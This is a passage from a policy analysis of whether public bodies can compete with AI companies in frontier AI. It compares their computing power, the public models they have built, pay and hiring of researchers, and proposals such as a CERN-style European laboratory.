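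Comparisons within a single case are more reliable because fewer other things change. NASA paid less for the Atlas V once SpaceX could bid, and researchers did more with Celera's genes once those genes were free to use. Both comparisons support competition and open access, but neither tests whether a public project can outcompete a company.

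## Computing power: what public bodies own and what they have built with it

Public bodies can buy the same AI chips as companies, just as the genome laboratories could buy the same sequencers as Celera. But public bodies own far fewer chips than companies do, and the gap has widened since 2019.

### How companies came to own most of the chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) estimates, from a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers, that companies held 80% of AI computing power in 2025, double their share in 2019. The leading company machines became 2.7 times as powerful each year and the leading public ones 1.9 times, while chips became about 1.6 times as fast. If both sides bought similar chips, companies were putting about 70% more of them into their largest machines each year, while public bodies were adding about 20% more and relying mainly on faster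 chips for their growth.

Money is the obvious reason. Each year, the hardware for a leading machine cost 1.9 times as much as the year before. By March 2025 the most powerful machine, Colossus in Memphis, had up to 200,000 chips and had cost its owner, the AI company xAI, about $7 billion. JUPITER, the largest public machine in Europe, had a budget of about €500 million, including running costs.

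The dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power, because many owners disclose little. Pilz and colleagues think the shares are still broadly right. But the dataset probably misses military and intelligence machines, and it lists machines by owner rather than user, so chips that a university rents from Amazon count toward Amazon's total.

A second estimate is based on chip sales and so covers much more of the market. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% included every other AI company, the smaller cloud firms, nearly all of China and every government, so the public share was probably well below 20%.

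An organisation can also lead by renting chips, as OpenAI mostly does. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier and 100,000 the year before that. Anthropic probably had more than a million, also mostly rented. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running. These estimates are rough, but OpenAI's is one of the firmer ones because the company has published the electrical capacity of its data centres.

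### American machines and the Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy runs many of the country's largest scientific computers. In October 2025 it announced two AI machines, Solstice and Equinox, for Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. Solstice will have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and Equinox will have 10,000, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025). The department expected Equinox in 2026 but gave no date for Solstice.

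Epoch AI counts a Blackwell chip as about 2.3 to 2.5 H100-equivalents, depending on the version. Solstice would have 230,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents, about a seventh of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Anthropic has agreed to rent a single data centre from xAI with about 300,000. OpenAI's computing power has been quadrupling every year. If that continued through 2026, Solstice would equal less than 4% of it by the end of that year.

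The department will share Solstice with industry. It described its deal with Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle as one of "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry", but did not announce how they would divide the chips. If public researchers got half, they would have about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

Lux, another of these partnership machines, opened at Oak Ridge in November 2026 (Amir, 2026, *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*). It is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal with the chip maker AMD, and it entered the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest computers, in 14th place (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). Lux has only about 10,000 AI chips, but it can still rank highly because the TOP500 tests high-precision arithmetic, which AI training mostly doesn't use, and because many AI companies never enter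 their machines.

Lux, Equinox and Solstice are part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists contributions from more than 15 federal agencies. The Department of Energy (2026) also announced more than $800 million from outside partners, some of it as computing credits and access to the partners' models.

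It is hard to tell how much of the federal money is new. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, notes that the mission began without additional funding. In Lockwood's understanding, the money for a $293 million call for research proposals in March 2026 came from other offices' research budgets, and some of an earlier $320 million package went to existing programmes. Lockwood's figures do not cover the $5 billion announced in July. Even if all of that were new and went on computing, it would be a tenth of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would spend on computing in 2026.

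Genesis can succeed without matching OpenAI. Its stated goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Many of its projects involve specialised models for subjects such as fusion, new materials and the power grid, and these models may need far less computing power than a general-purpose one. But the department has also said that researchers will use Equinox and Solstice to train "frontier models" for open science, and the comparison with companies is fair for that work.

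### Europe's supercomputers and gigafactories

The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers through EuroHPC JU, which owns JUPITER. The Jülich research centre in Germany hosts and runs the machine. JUPITER ranked fifth in the TOP500 in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). It has about 24,000 AI chips, each roughly equal to one H100. On that basis, OpenAI had about 70 times as much AI computing power at the end of 2025.

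The planned gigafactories would be much larger, but companies would lead them. Under the call the EU opened in July 2026, groups of companies and other investors raise the money, build the data centres and run them. The EU and national governments promise in advance to buy computing time once the sites are working, much as the US government did with its first order of Pfizer's vaccine.

| | Smaller sites | Larger sites |
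|---|---|---|
| Number | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Chips at full size | At least 75,000 each | At least 100,000 each |
| EU money, first phase | Up to €100 million each | Up to €200 million each |
| EU money, second phase | Up to €400 million each | Up to €800 million each |
| Bids due | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives the chip numbers and corrects early press reports that every site would have 100,000 chips. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) gives the funding figures. The EU is offering up to €5 billion, which national governments have to match to reach the €10 billion on offer.

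Most of the public money is not yet certain. The first phase accounts for only €1 billion of the EU's share, and the other €4 billion depends on a post-2027 budget that member states have not agreed. The EU's purchases at each site also cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). If governments match that, public bodies will pay for about a third and the operators will have to find customers for the rest.

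Those customers may include the big American cloud companies. Open Future, a European think tank, objects that a project meant to reduce Europe's dependence on these companies might need their business to be viable. The objection is reasonable, but without such customers the EU would have to pay for more of the capacity itself or build less of it.

The EU first asked for AI gigafactory bids by 12 November, then moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). It later gave bidders for the smaller sites until February. The official reason, given in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), was that governments needed time to complete their budget procedures. Having no bids three weeks before a deadline is weak evidence of low interest,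 since companies often submit at the last moment.

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) set the selection for early 2027, with the sites due to start work within 18 months, which puts the first phase alone in the second half of 2028.

At full size, the seven sites would have at least 600,000 chips. If these were Blackwells, they would equal about 1.5 million H100s, slightly less than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A planned cluster of 131,072 Blackwell chips would cost $6.6 billion, or about $50,000 a chip, according to Epoch AI's data. At that price, 600,000 chips would cost about $30 billion, leaving little of the €30 billion in planned public and private money for buildings and power. Newer chips would provide more computing power but would also cost more.

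| Holder | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | Owned, end of 2025 |
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Mostly rented, end of 2025 |
| Seven EU gigafactories | About 1.5 million | Planned, full size |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Mostly owned, end of 2025 |
| Solstice | 230,000 to 250,000 | Planned |
| Lux | About 25,000 | Running |
| JUPITER | About 24,000 | Running |

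### What an Apollo-sized budget would buy

A rich state could spend far more than this. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025) estimates what the United States could build if it spent the same share of GDP on AI as it did on past megaprojects. The Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4% of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today. NASA's whole budget at the height of the Apollo programme, about 0.8% of GDP, would be $244 billion.

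Berg and Ho used the larger figure to work out the biggest AI model that the project could train. They measured training in arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Spend $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware | $586 billion of hardware |
| Get 22 billion operations a second per dollar, improving by 30% a year | 1.7 × 10²² operations a second |
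| Use less precise numbers, which doubles the speed | 3.4 × 10²² a second |
| Allow for chips working at 40% of their top speed | 1.4 × 10²² a second |
| Train for 100 days, or 8.6 million seconds | 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations |

The result is about 300 times the estimate for xAI's Grok 3, the largest training run known at the time, and nearly 6,000 times the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. Berg and Ho thought the project could reach this scale by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend.

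They also estimated what the project could do if the government consolidated private chips. They started with about $99 billion of AI hardware already in the United States and added the $230 billion a year they expected American buyers to spend on more. By the end of 2027, this would give the project about 27 million H100-equivalents and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. That looks a little high, because 27 million H100s would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ operations with the same 40% and 100 days as in the first calculation.

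Even in 2025, an Apollo-sized budget only roughly matched what American companies were likely to spend on chips, and their spending has since grown far beyond it. Epoch AI expected total investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of American GDP. An Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion is about a quarter of that. To match the full amount, the US government would have to spend more than seven times the share of GDP that the Manhattan Project took in its most expensive year.

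The trillion dollars includes buildings and spending outside the United States, and it is spread across many companies. A public project would not need to outspend all of them together to have the largest laboratory, but it might struggle to stay ahead of even one. The hardware in Berg and Ho's first calculation equals about 17 million H100s. OpenAI has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity for 2027. If that means 12 GW, and chips keep becoming more efficient at the recent rate, OpenAI would have about 19 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year.

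OpenAI may well miss its forecast, which depends on future revenue and construction. Even so, a budget that looked large enough in 2025 to beat every company might now only match the biggest.

### Buying new chips or taking over existing ones

A government that buys new chips competes with companies for a limited supply. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% that year because of strong demand. If manufacturers cannot quickly make more, a government that spends an extra $244 billion will mostly drive up the price or take chips that others would have bought. Berg and Ho left this effect out of their estimate. The US government could use the Defense Production Act to get its chips sooner, as it did with vaccine supplies, but American companies that had already ordered chips would have to wait longer.

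Consolidation avoids the queue, since the chips are already installed and connected to power. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had probably fewer than four million H100-equivalents, or at most 2.4 times as many as OpenAI alone. OpenAI was quadrupling its computing power every year, so merging all three would have put the combined project about seven months ahead of OpenAI's own growth. Adding Google's and Meta's chips would have raised the total to about 11 million, with some double counting because Anthropic rents from Google, and extended the lead to about 16 months. Berg and Ho similarly estimated that consolidation alone would bring progress forward by about a year.

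This lead would be hard to use in full because companies use many of the chips to answer users' questions, choose advertisements or serve cloud customers. About half of Google's AI computing power, for example, goes to its cloud business. If the state moved these chips to training, it would shut down services that people pay for and would have to replace the revenue, which helps to buy next year's chips. Consolidation would do more to remove domestic rivals than to increase computing power, and foreign rivals would keep growing.

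Electricity limits both approaches. Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, more than New York City uses on average. They thought this was manageable because American companies already planned to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired generation in 2027.

The power figure is probably much too low. It appears to be based on the assumption that chips working at 40% of their top speed draw only 40% of their full power, but a chip waiting for data still draws most of its full power. Without that assumption, the figure would be 18.5 GW. OpenAI's numbers also suggest a higher figure. It had 1.9 GW for 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and even with two years of improving efficiency, 27 million would need about 17 GW.

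A single site of that size is hard to imagine by the end of 2027, because power plants of more than 3 GW have typically taken about five years to build. The project could instead spread its training over many sites, although that is technically harder. Leaving consolidated chips where they are therefore has another advantage, which is that it doesn't require a single large site.

Training also takes a minimum amount of time, however much a project spends. Developers normally test a new design at several smaller scales before risking a large run. A project that tried to jump from Grok 3 to a model 300 times larger would have to do these tests one after another, or gamble hundreds of billions of dollars on an untried design.

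### From Japan's Fifth Generation to BLOOM

Public bodies were trying to lead in AI long before they had to compete for Nvidia's chips. In 1982, Japan's industry ministry started the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason. The project cost about 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million) over ten years, less than a megaproject would. Eight Japanese electronics companies lent it researchers.

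The project set out to build special machines that would draw logical conclusions from stored facts, using many processors at once. Its engineers built them, the largest with 512 processors. But the project had committed itself to one design for a decade, while companies elsewhere were selling millions of ordinary processors and could afford to improve them every year. By 1992, customers could run similar programs on standard workstations, and hardly anyone wanted the special machines. The ministry gave the software away. The project did train many researchers.

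Later public projects have mostly bought commercial chips. In 2022, BigScience, an international group of more than 1,000 researchers, used the French public supercomputer Jean Zay to train the language model BLOOM. The company Hugging Face coordinated the work, and French public bodies gave computing time worth about €3 million. BLOOM trained for about four months on 384 Nvidia A100 chips. It had 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, which made it slightly larger than OpenAI's GPT-3. It could write in 46 human languages, and anyone could download it.

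BLOOM scored poorly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Stanford researchers measured about 30% for BLOOM and 42% for the original GPT-3, which was two years older. Google's sister company DeepMind had already reported about 68% for its model Chinchilla.

A shortage of chips explains only part of this. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in its training text. BLOOM was trained on about 366 billion tokens, which gives 3.9 × 10²³ operations. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 5.9 × 10²³, only 1.5 times as many. DeepMind had discovered that a smaller model trained on more text would do better, but BLOOM's builders had fixed their design before DeepMind published this result. They had also divided the training among many languages, while the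 test was in English.

### Falcon, Apertus and newer public models

The Technology Innovation Institute, which the government of Abu Dhabi funds, came closer to matching the companies by renting computing power from Amazon. It trained Falcon 180B on up to 4,096 of Amazon's A100 chips and released the model in September 2023. Falcon scored about 70% on MMLU, level with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and slightly ahead of Meta's Llama 2, the leading open model until then. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, scored 86%.

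Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, worked with the national supercomputing centre to train the language model Apertus, which they released in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Training took about six million chip-hours on up to 4,096 of the centre's own Nvidia GH200 chips.

In its developers' evaluation, Apertus averaged 67.5% on general language tests, compared with 67.3% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8% for Qwen2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Llama and Qwen models were about a year old. A newer Alibaba model with less than half as many parameters scored 67.8%. These tests are fairly easy, and good models get similar scores on them. Apertus was further behind in mathematics and programming.

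Compared with the largest company models, public models have fallen much further behind in the amount of training since 2023:

| Public model | Operations | Large company model of the time | Operations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Google's PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| Falcon 180B, 2023 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6 |
| Apertus, 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Grok 3 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 63 |

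Unlike the companies, the developers of Apertus published their training data and code as well as the model, and they left out websites whose owners had objected to the use of their text for AI. A government or hospital that needs to know what went into a model may therefore prefer Apertus. It is a small-scale success in setting the terms of use, but companies face little pressure from a weaker model to offer the same terms.

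More recent public efforts have not closed the gap. EuroLLM-22B, trained on a EuroHPC machine in Barcelona and described in early 2026, covers all 24 official EU languages. It has 22 billion parameters and was trained on about four trillion tokens, which took about a twelfth as many operations as training Apertus. In 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised $152 million to the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, for open models for scientists. The institute's Olmo 3 model, released that November, did better than Apertus in mathematics and programming after about a sixth as much initial training. As with BLOOM and Chinchilla, the people who designed the training mattered a great deal.

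Public bodies could also train much larger models on the machines they have. The Swiss centre owns more than 10,000 GH200 chips. If all of them ran for a year at the rate per chip achieved in training Apertus, they would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, 15 times as many as Apertus needed. The European Future AI Initiative's planned 100 million chip-hours a year would provide about the same, or more on newer chips. Either amount would exceed the computation used to train GPT-4 but fall well short of that used for Grok 3.

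If all of Solstice's chips trained one model for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, they would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, four times the estimate for Grok 3. But the Department of Energy would have to share the machine with its partners, and other scientists would have to wait. The department chose 278 projects for the Genesis Mission in July 2026.

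## Talent: who can hire and keep AI researchers

A public body with enough chips would still need people who know how to train a frontier model. Few people have done this, and nearly all of them work for companies that pay far more than governments normally can.

### What companies and governments pay

The largest offers are well known but rare. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire leading researchers for a new AI laboratory. The New York Times reported that one of them, 24-year-old Matt Deitke, accepted about $250 million over four years. That averages about $62.5 million a year, roughly 320 times the highest annual salary on the General Schedule, the main US federal pay scale.

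OpenAI's British accounts give a better idea of ordinary pay at a leading company. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that the company spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff. Salaries accounted for £87 million and shares for £168 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian report. The average cost per employee was £1.1 million a year earlier. The staff include salespeople and lobbyists, but researchers get the highest pay, so a typical employee probably gets less than the average and a leading researcher much more.

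| Employer, 2025 | Yearly pay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $62 million | One reported package, averaged over four years |
| OpenAI's UK company | £2.3 million | Average for all staff, including shares |
| US government contractors, including national laboratories | Up to $671,000 | The most the government will normally repay for one employee |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000 to £145,000 | Advertised pay for technical staff |
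| US federal government | Up to $195,200 | Limit on General Schedule salaries |
| Argonne National Laboratory | About $71,000 to $118,000 | Advertised pay for postdoctoral researchers |

OpenAI's average pay in Britain is 16 times the top salary that the UK institute advertised, or more than five times if shares are excluded.

The sums were even larger at Anthropic's flotation on 19 November 2026, but they had built up over several years. Employees held about 1.8 billion share options at an average price of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion other share awards (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*). At the flotation price of $83, their holdings were worth about $232 billion, or an average of $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*).

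A few early employees pull that average up. Cameron cites one estimate that 600 people hold more than $100 million each and up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million. If so, the typical employee has around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. Someone who joins now will receive shares at today's price and cannot expect them to rise almost thirtyfold, as the options did. A public laboratory should therefore compete more easily for new graduates than for people who would lose unvested shares by leaving.

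Anthropic's flotation could even help public employers, because people who have already made their money can afford a lower salary. The company let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and they can sell another 35% after it reports its 2026 earnings. An employee with $10 million in shares could soon have up to $4.5 million in cash before tax. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had already cashed out $14 billion by June, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). There is little sign yet that many of them are moving into government.

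A megaproject on the scale of Apollo could afford to match most of these salaries. Paying 1,000 researchers $10 million a year each would cost $10 billion, about 4% of an Apollo-sized budget. The harder problem would be persuading voters and other civil servants to accept such high pay. Smaller projects are short of money. If the European Future AI Initiative spread its first €1 billion over five years, it could pay about 75 people at OpenAI's British average, but only if it spent nothing on anything else.

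### Why extra money can raise pay without adding researchers

Training a new researcher takes years, so a sudden increase in public spending may mostly raise the pay of people already in the field. Goolsbee (1998) tested this in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* by comparing the pay of scientists and engineers with government spending on research and development, most of which goes on salaries. The pay data came from the Current Population Survey, a large US household survey.

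Scientists' and engineers' pay rose significantly when the government spent more on research, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely tied to defence. Part of each extra dollar therefore bought the same work at a higher price. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of how well research spending works may be 30 to 50% too high because they ignore this effect. Companies that received no government money also had to pay more for scientists, so public spending displaced some private research.

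Suppose there are 1,000 people who can train frontier models and companies pay them $1 million each. A government then offers another $500 million a year in salaries, while companies keep their total pay budget at $1 billion. The result depends on how quickly higher pay attracts new people:

| | Before | No new researchers | 5% more researchers for each 10% rise in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per researcher | $1 million | $1.5 million | About $1.3 million |
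| Working for companies | 1,000 | 667 | 763 |
| Working for the government | 0 | 333 | 382 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,145 |

If nobody new can join the field, the government spends $500 million to hire a third of the companies' staff, and the country gets no additional researchers. That is a poor result if the government wants more research, but it still helps if the goal is to overtake the companies.

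The companies could respond by raising their own budgets. To keep 900 of the 1,000 researchers, they would have to pay each one $5 million a year, or $4.5 billion in total. At that rate, the government could afford only 100 people. Anthropic alone had $131 billion on hand in October, before its flotation, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Goolsbee's results may not apply fully to AI. The effect on pay was largest in defence fields, where the government was a major source of demand. In AI, companies create most of the demand, so a modest public programme would hardly change pay. Physicists and mathematicians can also retrain as AI researchers in less time than a new doctorate takes, which makes the supply of AI researchers more flexible than that of, for example, aeronautical engineers.

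Over a longer period, governments can pay to train more people if they keep spending. The United States doubled the budget of its National Institutes of Health over the five years to 2003 and then held it roughly flat. Young scientists who had entered the field during the boom then had to compete for grant money that was no longer growing.

### Where AI doctorates go

*The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, *Science*, 2023) reports that almost 70% of new AI PhD graduates went into industry in 2020, up from about 21% in 2004. Companies were also hiring about eight times as many AI professors away from universities as they had in 2006.

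According to Stanford University's AI Index, about 41% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2011, and about 41% went into academia. By 2022, 71% went into industry and 20% into academia. Less than 1% took government jobs in 2021. These figures cover every branch of AI, and most of these graduates will never train a frontier model. The figures also predate the pay rises of 2025, which probably made industry even more attractive.

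Evidence from 2026 is more anecdotal. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and the economist Bharat Chandar (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving universities, including Stanford and the University of Texas, for AI companies. Frazier and Chandar worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern AI. Their own choice shows that some people turn these jobs down.

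Companies attract AI researchers with more computing power and data, as well as higher pay. Many scientists do accept government salaries. The US government employs about 200,000 scientists, according to Bruce and de Figueiredo, and just under half of them do research and development. But most of them work in fields where no company would offer them millions of dollars.

### What the UK AI Security Institute has built

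Britain's AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can recruit AI specialists. The government set it up in 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI, and it has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software that researchers elsewhere use to test AI models. Its staff have published a large study of AI persuasion in *Science* and regularly measure how good models are at hacking.

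The institute offers applicants "substantial funding and computing resources", priority access to leading models and a team that works like a start-up inside government. It does not advertise high pay. A recruitment pitch is only weak evidence of why people joined, but staff who came from the big companies must have had some reason other than salary.

Influence is probably one of those reasons, since few researchers at a company can hope to affect national policy as directly as the institute's directors did in November 2026. On 29 November they wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though they were highly uncertain. The institute published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*), and Burnham read parts of it to a committee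 of MPs that day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He then set out four principles for AI safety, which he planned to take to the G20 group of large economies.

Some senior staff have also stayed. Jade Leung, who worked at OpenAI before joining the institute, became its vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

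The institute still presents hiring as a constraint, telling applicants that it is growing quickly and that "we need top talent". It has a much easier task than a public project that wants to lead in AI, because it tests models and does not build frontier ones. A hundred good people can find many of the weaknesses in a company's model, but OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands to develop, run and sell theirs.

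### Turnover at the American testing centre

The closest American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had less stable leadership. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration, and the government gave the centre a new name and mission that June. Another director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months. No one gave a reason, according to *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026).

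Directors of government bodies often leave when administrations change, so these departures should not be blamed on pay. They are also weak evidence of how long ordinary engineers stay. But frequent changes of leadership make it harder to promise recruits that their work will continue. By October, a Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), was calling for the US government to rebuild its expertise.

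Britain has also changed prime ministers and governing parties since 2023, but each new government kept the institute. Burnham, a Labour prime minister, publicly credited his Conservative predecessor Rishi Sunak with creating it. This support from both parties costs nothing and may matter as much to a cautious recruit as another £50,000 a year.

### Ways around the pay limits

Governments can create special pay scales for people with scarce skills, and the UK institute's advertised salaries are already based on one. In 2025, its highest-paid technical staff received about £145,000, made up of a civil service salary of about £69,000 and a "technical allowance" of about £76,000. For years, British public bodies needed a Treasury minister's approval to pay anyone £150,000 or more, which may be why the scale stopped just below that.

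The US Department of Homeland Security has a separate pay system for cybersecurity staff, which in rare cases could pay about $376,000 in 2025, 50% more than a cabinet secretary earned. Congress authorised the system in 2014, but the department did not launch it until 2021, and a seven-year wait would make any such scheme useless in AI.

**Contractor-run laboratories.** Companies, universities and non-profit groups run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. Staff at these 16 are not civil servants, so the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, does not apply to them. The government capped the pay it would reimburse at $671,000 per employee in 2025, but the law lets agencies make exceptions for scientists and engineers. Such a laboratory could therefore pay several times what a federal agency can while keeping its staff and know-how for decades. To offer millions,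 it would need many exceptions or money from other sources.

Secondments let experts join for a year or two without giving up their careers. In December 2025 the US government announced the Tech Force, a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Companies including Apple, Google and OpenAI signed up as partners. A two-year term suits a specific project such as building a test, but frontier AI changes so fast that a public body would have to keep replacing its most up-to-date people.

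People who work for both sides also have conflicts of interest. In 2026, Matt Clifford took a senior post at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from being shared. American law generally forbids federal officials from working on matters that affect their own investments, so an Anthropic researcher who joined the government with shares they could not yet sell might have to avoid the subjects they were hired to work on.

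A government can avoid recruiting AI researchers by paying companies for their researchers' work. In 2025, the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. This gives the government immediate access to excellent researchers, but the companies keep the know-how and decide who works on what. A $200 million contract also gives the government little leverage over a company with more than $100 billion in the bank. The government still needs some experts of its own to judge what it is buying, as NASA did with SpaceX.

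A contractor-run laboratory looks the most promising of these options for a public body that wants to build frontier models itself, because it combines higher pay with permanent staff. Special pay scales and secondments may be enough if the body only needs to test models or set the terms of their use.

### When AI agents do the research

All of this assumes that AI research will continue to depend on scarce researchers. If AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, can replace researchers, a public body will need fewer people but will depend more on having the best agents.

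There is some evidence that AI agents already reduce the number of researchers a laboratory needs. Frazier cites OpenAI's estimate that, for its median researcher, agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days' work for every day of human labour. If all that work were useful, a team of 100 and its agents would do 410 days' work each day. To match that, a public laboratory would need 410 researchers without agents, or 100 with the same agents.

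This probably overstates the advantage, because agents may do a lot of work that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing. But companies expect agents to become more important. On Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails. The British institute's directors also see evidence that companies are speeding up development by using AI to build their next models.

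It is less clear that agents can replace researchers altogether. In the passages of their letter that Byrne transcribes, the same directors say it is highly uncertain how far this will go and whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. OpenAI's estimate does not settle the question because it measures how much work agents do, not who decided which work was worth doing.

AI agents might write code and run experiments quickly without being good at deciding which new ideas to try. In that case, they would make the best researchers more productive and probably more expensive to hire, so a public body would still have to compete for those researchers. If agents also learn to choose good ideas, researchers' pay should matter less.

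In both cases, a public laboratory would need agents as good as the companies' own, and it may not be able to get them. OpenAI's researchers use models that are months ahead of those the public can buy. The UK institute gets priority access to leading models but uses it mainly to study risks. The standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic also forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones.

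Open models, which anyone can download and run, avoid those terms but are less capable. The AI Security Institute found that the best recent ones were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap in AI research is similar, a public laboratory using open models would be four to seven months behind the companies' public models and further behind their internal ones. The gap could grow, because the companies would be using better agents to build the next generation of models.

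A government could require access to unreleased AI models through its contracts or by law. That may be easier than recruiting hundreds of leading researchers, but running agents on those models would also take a great deal of computing power, which most public bodies do not have.

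## Proposals to put frontier AI in one public body

A public body that wants to lead in frontier AI can compete with private companies, work with them, exclude them or take them over. Its choice determines how many chips and researchers it must win from them and how much it depends on laws that keep others out.

### Competing in the open: a CERN for AI

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published the most detailed plan for a public laboratory that would compete without special legal protection. It estimated in 2024 that the laboratory would cost €30–35 billion over three years, with a central figure of €31.5 billion:

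| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips | €13 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion |
| 3,000 staff | €4.5 billion |
| Energy | €1.5 billion |
| Other operations | €1 billion |

Each superchip contains two B200 chips, so the target of 200,000 superchips equals about 900,000 H100s in computing power. That is little more than half of what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025. No government had agreed to pay for the superchips at that point.

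The staffing budget, which allows an average of €500,000 a year per person, is also out of date. Matching what OpenAI's British company spent per employee in 2025 would bring the laboratory's total cost to roughly €50 billion.

The Centre for Future Generations concedes that companies could easily outcompete a public project for talent. It proposes hiring a few prominent scientists who will attract others, as the British and American testing institutes did. Britain's experience supports this approach for a team of about 100 that tests models, but a laboratory with 3,000 staff would need many people who don't know the prominent scientists. Such a laboratory might bring some Europeans home, since more than 13% of AI researchers who went to graduate school in Europe now work in the United States.

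The centre also advises against trying to beat American companies at their current methods. It would fund three to ten research programmes on neglected ways to make AI trustworthy, such as systems with mathematically provable limits on their behaviour. This is a better bet than Japan's Fifth Generation project, which committed to one unusual design for a decade. But a laboratory that explores alternatives may not have the most capable models, so its founders might have to choose between trustworthy AI and frontier AI.

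Of the historical cases, the genome race is the most similar to this plan, because both sides could buy the same machines and neither could exclude the other. However, the public consortium started ahead of Celera and had to sequence the genome only once.

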